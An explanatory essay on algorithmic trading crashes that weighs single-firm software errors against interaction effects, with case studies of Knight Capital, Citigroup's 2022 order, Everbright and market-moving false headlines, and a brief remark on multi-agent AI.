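# Algorithmic trading crashes: software errors or interaction effects

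## Automated markets and the two explanations of their crashes

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other securities, deciding when to trade, at what price and in what quantity. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and in large volume, holding small positions briefly. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) puts these firms' share of all trading in financial markets at 40 to 60 percent. Automation has made trading cheaper and, on ordinary days, smoother, but it has also brought accidents that happen too fast for anyone to intervene. On 6 May 2010, the prices of some of the largest US companies collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $450 million through orders it never meant to send.

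Crashes in automated markets have two broad explanations. The first is a single-system error, in which a fault in one firm's software, data, controls or order entry makes its system do something the firm did not intend. Competent engineering can remove the fault. The second is an interaction effect, in which traders' reactions to one another produce the price move. This can happen even when every system works as its owner intended. Telling the two apart requires knowing how an order moves a price.

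### How an order moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose a share last traded at $100.00 and these buyers are waiting when someone sends an order to sell 1,500 shares at whatever price buyers will pay.

| Price offered | Shares wanted at that price | Shares the new order sells there |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 500 | 500 |
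| $99.90 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.60 | 400 | 400 |
| $99.00 | 800 | 300 |
| $95.00 | 1,000 | 0 |

The exchange matches the order with the highest offer first and works downwards, using up the first three offers and part of the fourth. The seller receives $149,510, about $99.67 a share. The last trade takes place at $99.00, so the price has fallen by 1% although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

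If the buyer at $99.00 withdraws a moment before the order arrives, the last 300 shares sell for $95.00, and the same order moves the price by 5%. The difference is liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, saw the same contrast in real order books. Apple's book was dense with offers, while Goldman Sachs's had many empty price levels. They counted nine sudden jumps or drops in Apple's share price during 2008 and 124 in Goldman's. The mechanism is simple arithmetic, but a comparison of two companies only illustrates it and does not test it.

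### The traders behind the offers

Many of the waiting offers belong to market makers, traders who offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. This is risky because the price may keep falling while a market maker holds shares it has just bought. Some market makers register with an exchange and accept a duty to quote prices continuously. But Kirilenko and Lo point out that a firm can do the same work without registering and is then free to leave when trading becomes dangerous.

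High-frequency traders and market makers are overlapping but distinct groups. Some high-frequency traders post offers and wait, while others mainly take offers already in the order book. In a study of the E-mini, a futures contract on the main US large-company share index, Kirilenko and two co-authors found that the high-frequency traders who did not supply liquidity earned the most.

Pension funds and other large investors trade through execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small ones and send them to the market over time. Splitting an order can get a better price. In the table, someone selling 1,500 shares at once has to accept the lower prices further down, whereas three orders of 500 might all sell near $100.00 if new buyers have time to arrive between them. The programmer has to choose a pace and decide what information the program uses to keep to it.

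Cross-market arbitrageurs link markets by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. If the E-mini falls while a fund that holds the same shares has not yet moved, an arbitrageur buys the E-mini and sells the fund, which supports the first price and lowers the second until they agree. This keeps prices consistent on most days, but on a bad day it spreads a fall in one market to all the others within seconds.

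### Faulty parts or sound parts that combine badly

People have mostly proposed the error explanation case by case. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Bloomberg TV the day after his firm's loss that the cause was "a very large software bug", since removed. After the May 2010 crash, rumours circulated that a trader had mistyped an order, until the regulators' interim report dispelled them. When the US natural gas market swung in growing waves and then fell heavily in June 2011, the market-data firm Nanex blamed one rogue algorithm. The remedies that follow from this view are, as with other software, more testing, more careful installation of new code, and pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks inside a firm that block an order before it reaches the market.

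Kirilenko, who was chief economist of the US futures regulator from 2010 to 2012, and Lo, a financial economist at MIT, accept that firms should always try to reduce errors, but argue that this "is not sufficient". In a competitive market, they say, decisions that are "optimal" for each algorithm or firm may combine in ways that leave the whole system more prone to disruption. They draw this conclusion from a handful of incidents and do not measure how often it holds. Part of their evidence also fits the view that software errors cause the crashes. Kirilenko and Lo note that two stock-market launches failed for technical reasons within two months in 2012, and take this as a sign of something more general than isolated computer errors. But frequent errors may point to careless or overstretched engineering rather than interaction effects.

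The computer scientist Dave Cliff and the software engineer Linda Northrop give a more developed version in *The Global Financial Markets*, a review they wrote for the UK government in 2011. They describe the markets as a very large system of systems, in which exchanges, banks, funds and trading firms each build and run their own systems and nobody designed the whole. The whole is hard to predict because its parts change, as people and programs both learn, and because even someone with perfect knowledge of every part might be unable to work out what the parts will do together.

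Cliff and Northrop's best illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. The structure was sound and the walkers were doing nothing wrong, but the interaction between them caused a problem that took two years to fix. Cliff and Northrop regard the crash of May 2010 as the same type of failure, and note that the regulators named no bug as a cause in their final report.

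In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are practically inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interaction among their parts. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part reaches the next with little slack in between. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, used 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork inside a trading firm to argue that automated markets have both properties. They also suggest that firms could curb some of the risk by adopting practices from organisations with unusually good safety records, which gives good engineering a real but limited role.

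Regulators have attributed at least one crash to interaction effects. When the staff report on the May 2010 crash came out, the futures commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit" and, in *Crash Cart* (2010), blamed much of the damage on the links between markets.

### Trigger and amplifier

Much of the disagreement about what causes a crash comes from not distinguishing its trigger from its amplifiers. The trigger is the first order, error or piece of news that moves the price. An amplifier is any reaction by other traders that moves the price further in the same direction, such as a market maker withdrawing buy offers after a fall or a fund selling because its risk rules force it to.

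A short formula keeps the two apart. Let g, the feedback gain, be the further price move, as a fraction of the first, that the first move provokes through other traders' reactions. If a sale lowers the price by 1% and g is 0.5, the reactions take off another 0.5%. That second fall provokes reactions of its own, worth 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on. As long as g is below 1 the series adds up to a finite sum:

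total move = first move / (1 − g)

For a first move of 1%, such as the one in the order book above, the results are these.

| Feedback gain g | Total move | Part of it due to reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 point |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 20% | 19 points |

As the gain rises, the total move grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.5 doubles the move, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples it. A market can therefore have a lot of feedback for years without anybody noticing. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014), who modelled high-frequency market makers reacting to one another, likewise say that the harm from any feedback loop may show only once the loop is strong enough.

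The formula also shows two ways to shrink a crash. With a gain of 0.95, halving the first move reduces the total from 20% to 10%. Lowering the gain to 0.9 has the same effect, and it also halves the total for every later trigger, whether a bug, a false headline or an ordinary sale.

This calculation assumes a constant gain, but in a real market the gain changes. It may rise during a fall as buyers withdraw and the order book thins out, or drop when bargain hunters arrive. If it reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers or a circuit breaker, an exchange rule that halts or limits trading when a price moves too far too fast. The formula describes how a fall builds up but cannot forecast the size of any particular crash. It also doesn't explain where the gain comes from, which depends on the trading rules.

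### Two questions to ask of any crash

In March 2012 the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares on its own exchange at $15.25, and within a second and a half the price had dropped to less than a tenth of a cent. Kirilenko and Lo trace this to a bug in the exchange's software that affected shares whose ticker symbols came early in the alphabet. The crash would not have happened if that one faulty part had worked.

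From 6 to 9 August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses, in one case more than 30% in a week. Lo and a colleague, Amir Khandani, proposed that one or more funds had to sell a large portfolio quickly to raise cash or cut debt. The sales pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. Lo and Khandani reconstructed these events from simulated and market-wide data because the funds would not comment at the time. If their account is right, this crash too would have happened even if every program had worked as its owner wished, so debugging would not have prevented it.

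Other cases are harder to classify. When Facebook's shares were due to start trading in May 2012, the Nasdaq exchange's software had to compute an opening price from the waiting orders. Because interest was so heavy, the calculation took up to five milliseconds instead of the usual 40 microseconds or less. In that time traders changed or cancelled orders, so the software started again, and more changes came in. Staff had to break the loop by hand. This was a design error, and a program that ignored late changes would have avoided it. Yet hundreds of hours of testing had missed the error, which appeared only when thousands of impatient traders were using the software.

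Crashes with both causes need the most care. Suppose a mistaken order starts a fall in prices, and other firms' programs, all working properly, make it five times larger. Correcting the mistake would have prevented the crash that day, but a deliberate order of the same size would have set off the same reactions. In such a case, answering the first question identifies the trigger, and the second has to be asked separately about the programs that amplified the fall.

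A program counts as working "as its owner wished" if it follows the owner's instructions, however unwise they were. A fund that tells its execution algorithm to sell at a set pace, whatever the price, may regret the result, but someone who checked the program against those instructions would find no defect.

The causes of these crashes matter for AI because accidents from unreliable systems should become rarer as AI systems improve, but accidents from interaction may not. Better agents can still react to one another, and a developer who tests one agent alone will not see what many of them do together. Large numbers of independently built programs have traded against one another in markets for years, and some of the results are on record.

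### The main cases by date

- 2007–2008: thousands of mini flash crashes, sudden falls or jumps in a single security that are often over within seconds, in large US companies' shares.
- 6–9 August 2007: heavy losses at computer-driven hedge funds with similar holdings.
- 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash, which began in the E-mini and spread to US shares and funds.
- 8 June 2011: widening price swings and then a crash in US natural gas.
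- 23 March 2012: the collapse of BATS's shares on its own exchange.
- 18 May 2012: the delayed start of trading in Facebook's shares on Nasdaq.
- 1 August 2012: Knight Capital's unintended orders.
- 23 April 2013: a brief fall in US shares after a false news report on Twitter of explosions at the White House.
- 15 October 2014: a sharp swing and reversal in US government bonds.
- 24 August 2015: extreme falls in US shares and exchange-traded funds just after the opening.
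- 7 October 2016: a sudden fall in the pound during early Asian trading.
- 21 June 2017: a collapse and recovery in the cryptocurrency ether on one exchange.
- 2 May 2022: a fall in European shares after a mistaken order at Citigroup.
- 10 October 2025: a crash in cryptocurrencies, with forced sales on a very large scale.

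## Knight Capital, August 2012: an error inside one firm

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them. Among the large cases since 2010, Knight's is the best candidate for an error confined to one system.

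### From retired code to runaway orders

The program was a router. It took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router could still run an old function called "Power Peg", which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the fault went unnoticed because nobody used Power Peg any more.

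Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch its Retail Liquidity Program. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange hoped to win back trading it had lost to market makers, including Knight. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part, and meant this code to replace Power Peg. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would now start the new code instead, but this was safe only if the old code had been removed from every server.

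Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On seven servers the flag now started the new code, while on the eighth it started Power Peg, which ran without a counter.

Knight received warnings that morning. Some flagged orders for pre-market trading reached the router, and at about 8:01 an internal system began sending e-mails containing the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

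Once trading began, Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

### Why the router never stopped

Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. It keeps sending child orders as long as the counter shows shares left to buy.

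| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Left to buy, counter working | Left to buy, counter cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 0, router stops | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | – | 300 |
| 19,000 | 1,900,000 | – | 300 |

Because the counter was cut off, the amount left to buy never fell, so the condition for stopping was never met. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

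The customer and the order size in the table are invented, but the last row is close to the real average. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades of roughly 100 shares for each order. These trades totaled over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of these stocks. In the other 74 it was short about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

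Closing these positions was expensive because Knight's own orders had raised the prices of what it bought and lowered the prices of what it sold. The next day Knight put its loss at $440 million (Popper, 2012, *New York Times*). The SEC later put it at more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined positions. The loss left Knight short of capital, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with a competitor, GETCO.

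Knight may also have lost money on trades that it reversed within the 45 minutes. The news site IVN quoted an estimate by the market-data firm Nanex that Knight was losing about 15 cents on every pair of trades in one company's shares, 40 times a second. That pace cannot have been typical, because the SEC's totals work out to an average of about ten trades a second in each stock.

### The controls Knight did not have

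In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to the markets to control the risks of that access. It found that Knight's router and the procedures around it lacked:

- a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it;
- a procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally;
- a limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block further orders;
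- written procedures for installing new code, including a check by a second technician;
- guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had pre-trade controls, but most of them acted before an order reached the router, and the error arose inside the router. One control kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders, such as the 212 orders, that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction.

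The unwanted shares accumulated in an account to which Knight had assigned a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to its system for sending orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not display limits or send automatic alerts, and under heavy trading its reports became delayed and inaccurate.

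If Knight's systems had blocked all new orders once unwanted positions reached $100 million, the firm would have lost far less. As a rough estimate, positions growing at the average pace would have reached that limit in about 41 seconds, and a 7% loss on them would have been $7 million. The true pace surely varied, but the saving is so large that this hardly matters. Knight also knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when losses passed a limit.

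According to the SEC, even simpler steps could have prevented the event. Checking the servers again could have revealed the one the technician had missed. If Knight had included the 97 e-mails in its monitoring, staff might have fixed the problem before the market opened. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, criticized this reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He argued that statements about what people should have done describe events that did not happen and don't explain why sensible people acted as they did. The rule required "reasonably designed" controls, and in his view the SEC judged Knight's design by its result, since the same controls would have passed as reasonable the day before. He also pointed out that most engineers would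 try going back to the last working version, as Knight's staff did.

Allspaw is right that the order is a poor guide to what Knight's engineers were thinking. It lists breaches of a rule and omits the pressures on the people involved and anything they did well. The missed server is also far easier to see now than it was in July 2012. But his objection applies much less to the missing limit on the firm's exposure. Such a limit stops excessive orders whatever their cause, so a firm can install one without foreseeing a particular bug, and the rule already required it before the accident.

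Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday morning. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. When its compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls that year, they mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

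Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, head of its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

### What happened to prices

The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did more than half of the trading. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*. One was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

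The moves were smaller on average. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks rose by about 4% where Knight built up large holdings and fell by about 4% where it built up large short positions. Prices returned to their earlier levels in one day, but large investors' costs of trading these stocks stayed higher for over a week.

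Other traders therefore reacted. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found a similar response in options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. The gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Market makers who protect themselves like this provide less liquidity, so Knight's next orders would have moved prices further. That is an amplifier, but nobody can calculate the feedback gain from these figures, because Knight kept pushing prices for 45 minutes and its own orders account for an unknown share of every move.

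Knight's error did not cause a market-wide crash, even though its unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. The sale of E-mini futures at the start of the May 2010 crash was worth $4.1 billion, according to Min and Borch. The comparison is crude, since Knight spread its trades over 154 stocks and a longer period, but it shows that a large mistaken order is not enough to bring down a market.

The direction of Knight's orders probably mattered most. Knight bought one group of stocks and sold another for nearly the same amount, so its orders put little net pressure on the market as a whole. The price rises and falls largely cancelled out, leaving cross-market arbitrageurs little to pass on to index futures and funds. If all 212 customers had been selling, the same bug would have produced billions of dollars of one-way selling, which would have been much more dangerous.

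Some traders also pushed prices back. The Japan Times' editorial *When speed kills* (2012) says that other companies, using their own programs, recognised the errors and began trading against Knight. Selling to a buyer who is paying too much is profitable, and it holds the price down. The editorial gives no trading data, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the return of prices within a day is consistent with it. Circuit breakers for individual stocks were a further backstop. Hamilton (2012), in *SEC Chair Schapiro Speaks on Market Infrastructure*, reports that they were in place by that October. They limit how far a stock's price can move, but do not stop a firm from sending the orders.

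Power Peg also could not begin trading in stocks that no customer had chosen, because it sent child orders only for parent orders it had received. Any wider damage had to come through other traders' reactions, which stayed weak.

### Was Knight a "normal accident"?

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, offers a serious objection to calling Knight a single-system error. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, even if they are rare or unpredictable. Events run in a sequence that nobody planned, and operators cannot see it or understand it in time to step in.

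In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells Perrow's example of a coffee maker on a passenger aircraft. A fire kept reigniting, the aircraft landed without flaps or reverse thrust, its brakes burned, and it ran off the end of the runway. Installing a coffee maker is not complicated, but in a complex system even a simple addition can have large consequences.

Knight matches this description closely. Old code does no harm if nobody runs it, moving the counter caused no trouble for seven years, and reusing a flag is a common shortcut. The missed server would have mattered little if Power Peg had still had its counter, or if the flag had been new. The disaster happened only because all of these occurred together. The staff could not understand what was happening in time, and their attempted fix spread the problem to seven more servers.

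Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, made a similar point at an SEC meeting on market technology two months after the accident. Allspaw quotes her as saying that in many accidents "each individual component worked exactly the way it was expected to work", and that the surprise came from the interactions. She was speaking of accidents in general. At Knight, not every component worked, because Power Peg had been defective since 2005 and the installation was incomplete. But Perrow allows for small failures that combine, so the objection still stands.

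Ownership of the parts is a better way to distinguish Knight's failure from the other crashes. Knight owned the old code, the counter, the flag and all eight servers, so its staff could inspect and change any of them without asking another firm. In the other crashes, the interaction effects arose between traders who could not read one another's programs and had no authority to alter them. Both kinds of accident involve interaction in Perrow's sense, but one firm acting alone can repair only the kind that happened at Knight.

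Software errors and interaction effects also differ in how they show up in testing. Knight's router would never have stopped sending orders even if every other trader had been replaced by a simple program that filled whatever order it received. A test on the eighth server with one flagged order would have revealed the fault. Ed Schlesinger, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, made the same distinction in Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). He said one firm's code can be reviewed, but nobody can judge how it will interact with thousands of other firms' algorithms until it is in use.

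Perrow's theory does not distinguish failures inside one firm from failures that arise between firms. Min and Borch observe that he mostly treats a technological system as isolated from its surroundings and says little about the links between different organisations' systems. They apply the theory both to Knight's collapse, at the level of the firm, and to the crash of May 2010, at the level of the market. The theory may well be right about both, but everyone who could have prevented Knight's collapse worked for Knight.

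Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, put more of the blame on the market. They regard disruptions like Knight's as the natural consequence of replacing independent regional exchanges with one tightly connected national market. That structure helps explain how a single router could reach so many stocks so quickly, but it does not explain the broken counter. A slower market would have given Knight's staff more time, but the fault would have remained.

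Knight could have found the fault because it owned the software, but ownership didn't guarantee that it would. Allspaw doubts that any engineer can list every active and inactive path through a large program. He cites Leveson's 1992 review of the Space Shuttle's software, which found worrying gaps even though NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining the code. Perrow adds in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards bring complications of their own. A limit on the firm's exposure could, for instance, block good orders on a busy day. For Knight, that would have meant some lost business and annoyed customers, which is minor compared with losing $460 million.

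## Errors that set off other traders: false headlines and mistaken orders

Knight Capital's unintended buying and selling nearly cancelled out across the market. Four other errors pushed a whole market in one direction, and other traders then pushed it further. Citigroup in London and Everbright Securities in Shanghai sent mistaken orders, and false news reports moved US shares in 2013 and 2025. In the feedback formula, the share of each move that came from reactions to the error, rather than from the error itself, is the gain, g. A gain of 0.5 means that reactions caused half the move.

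### Citigroup, 2 May 2022: how $58 million became $444 billion

That morning Citigroup's London arm received a client's request to sell futures on a global share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a partial hedge. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated and fined the firm. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Each regulator published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

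The order-entry screen had one box for the value of a sale and another for the number of index units to sell. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed, which was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing index price, multiplied it by 58 million units, and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

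At 08:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest reported soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It worked, but because of the missing data its message showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the list, then clicked "OK" on a final box showing a remaining total of about $196 billion.

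The FCA's figures, which are rounded and do not add up exactly, show where the basket went.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Algorithmic trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
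| Citigroup actually sold | 283, each in part | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm made the last reduction, from tens of billions of dollars to $1.4 billion, by pacing its sales to the usual volume of trading at each hour. The FCA found that it performed as Citigroup expected. If the trader had chosen to sell everything at once, the damage would have been far worse.

The teams responsible for catching such errors did not catch this one before the trader did. The team that monitored the trading desk's orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed a large and growing short position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Another monitoring team sent an e-mail at 09:31.

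Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The Stockholm and Helsinki exchanges added fines of 6 million kronor and €350,000. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, staff handling a client's matched purchase and sale had sent buy orders for 2 million shares to an exchange without the sale, which cost $2.7 million.

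### How much of the fall was Citigroup's own?

Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI Europe ex UK index, which covers large companies in continental Europe, stood just over 4% below its previous close. The Nordic exchanges reported falls of about 8% in Sweden, 7% in Finland and 6.5% in Denmark, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* that the Dutch index lost around 3% and the Belgian index over 5%. Prices on the Nordic exchanges were back near their earlier levels after about seven minutes.

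The fall briefly removed €300 billion from the value of European shares, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. A lower price reduces the value of all of a company's shares, including those nobody sold, so the gap between this figure and Citigroup's $1.4 billion is a poor measure of how much other traders reacted.

The hard blocks are a better clue. The mistaken basket copied the MSCI Europe ex UK index, so each company's share of the basket matched its weight in the index. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion basket before trading began, which removed companies that made up about 57% of the index and left Citigroup selling only the other 43%.

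Shares that Citigroup never sold almost certainly fell too, and those falls can only have come from other traders, such as cross-market arbitrageurs. If those shares had kept their prices, the shares Citigroup was selling would have had to fall by more than 9% on average to bring the index down by 4%. An average fall that large would exceed the fall in Sweden, the worst-hit national market in these reports.

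The companies Citigroup was not selling account for 57% of the index's fall if they fell as much as the others, and about 40% if they fell half as much. Neither figure includes the effect of other traders' selling in the shares that Citigroup did sell. As a rough estimate, reactions therefore probably made up around half of the fall or more, which would put the feedback gain at 0.5 or above.

This estimate is uncertain because it relies on index figures and assumptions about individual shares. Records of who traded would settle the question. The FCA also measured the fall from the previous day's close, so part of it may have happened before the mistake. If one of the four points was lost before then, the shares Citigroup was selling would have needed to fall by only 7% to explain the rest, which is easier to believe, at least for the hardest-hit markets.

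The timing weakly supports the same conclusion. Nordic prices had recovered by roughly 09:04, yet Citigroup's short position was still growing quickly at 09:07. If its sales alone had been holding prices down, prices should have stayed down while the sales continued. But Citigroup's controls may already have suspended most of the orders by then, and buyers had had time to arrive.

Bloomberg quoted John Plassard, a director at the investment firm Mirabaud, as saying "the problem is not the mistake per se" and blaming the algorithms and stops it triggered. Stops are standing orders to sell once a price falls to a set level, so they can obviously amplify a fall, but Plassard was commenting from outside and gave no figures. Liquidity was also about a quarter below normal because of a UK public holiday, which would have enlarged the effect of Citigroup's own sales. According to the Nordic exchanges'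 analysis, Citigroup was the largest seller during eight minutes of trading in which volume was about five times the average.

### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

Everbright, a Chinese broker, ran a cross-market arbitrage program that traded an exchange-traded fund against the shares the fund held. Just after 11:05 that morning, a faulty function for re-sending unfilled orders produced 26,082 unintended buy orders in about two seconds. China's securities regulator put their total value at 23.4 billion yuan, of which about 7.3 billion went through before the firm could stop them. A check that the desk had enough money for its orders should have prevented this, but it did not work for orders of that type.

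The Shanghai Composite index rose by more than 5% within minutes. Traders who saw the largest banks and oil companies jump together guessed that the government was about to announce good news, and some bought as well. Everbright did not publicly admit the fault until after two in the afternoon, and the index closed slightly down. Before the admission, Everbright had been selling index futures and fund units to protect itself against the fall it knew was likely. The regulator treated this as insider trading and imposed penalties of about 523 million yuan.

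Everbright's own orders probably caused most of the first jump. They were orders to buy at any price on offer, and they used up the waiting offers in the biggest companies' order books faster than a person could have read the news. But other firms' programs could have joined in at that speed, and the buying in the minutes that followed was partly imitation. It is reasonable to put the error's share above half, but that is a guess. The reversal does not help to measure that share, because Everbright's hedging contributed to the afternoon's fall.

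People who bought as the price rose acted reasonably. In an order book, a faulty program's purchases look the same as an informed buyer's, and traders who assume the buyer is informed are often right.

### Two false headlines

Some trading programs scan a headline for words such as "explosion" or "tariff", check who published it, and send orders within a fraction of a second. Other programs respond only to the price. People see the headline a few seconds later, often after the market has started moving, and may take the move as confirmation that the headline is true.

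On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report almost at once, and the index recovered its losses within about six minutes of the message.

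The false report of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. US shares had been falling steeply since President Trump announced broad new tariffs on 2 April. On the morning of 7 April, a television interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president might pause them for 90 days, and Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Shortly after ten o'clock, users of the social network X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The business channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, and the news agency Reuters passed it on.

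The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had been down by as much as 4.7% earlier that morning. After the headline it was up by as much as 3.4%, and much of the swing took place within about ten minutes. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared within minutes.

No program sent a mistaken order in either case, so in one sense other traders caused the whole price move. But someone who sold because of a reported attack on the White House was reacting to the headline, not to other traders, and would have sold even if no one else had. Only the selling in response to the fall itself counts towards the feedback gain.

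On 9 April 2025, two days after the false headline, Trump announced an actual 90-day tariff pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5% that day. The true news therefore moved the market at least as much as the false version had. A large feedback loop is not needed to explain the false headline's effect, since buyers who believed it paid roughly what such news turned out to be worth. The comparison is loose, because market conditions had changed by 9 April and some of the early swing on 7 April came before the headline.

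There is no true report to compare with the 2013 message, which said that someone had bombed the White House and hurt the president. A 1% fall is modest for such news, which suggests that either few traders believed the message or it didn't last long enough for more of them to act. Either way, we cannot tell from the index alone which traders reacted to the headline and which followed the price. Low feedback is the more natural reading, but the evidence for it is thin.

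### Which errors would a more capable system have caught?

Citigroup could have stopped the order with controls it already used elsewhere. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the London desk had none. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the whole order. A limit on each order relative to the stock's usual daily volume would have done the same, and Citigroup already applied one to orders that bypassed its algorithms. The Helsinki exchange's disciplinary committee called the slip a "quite easily recurring manual error", according to Finextra, and thought it reasonable to expect controls to stop it.

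A more capable checker would be worth having for smaller errors. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup installed the $4 billion block in London, but it would not stop an order for $580 million that should have been $58 million. Software that could read the client's request and work out the hedge it required might detect the extra zero. It would also need to be able to stop the order, since the trader in the accident clicked past hundreds of correct warnings.

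Better testing would also have helped. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. Testing the whole path with the data feed switched off might have exposed the misleading −58,000,000. At both Everbright and Knight, a working limit would have stopped most of the orders.

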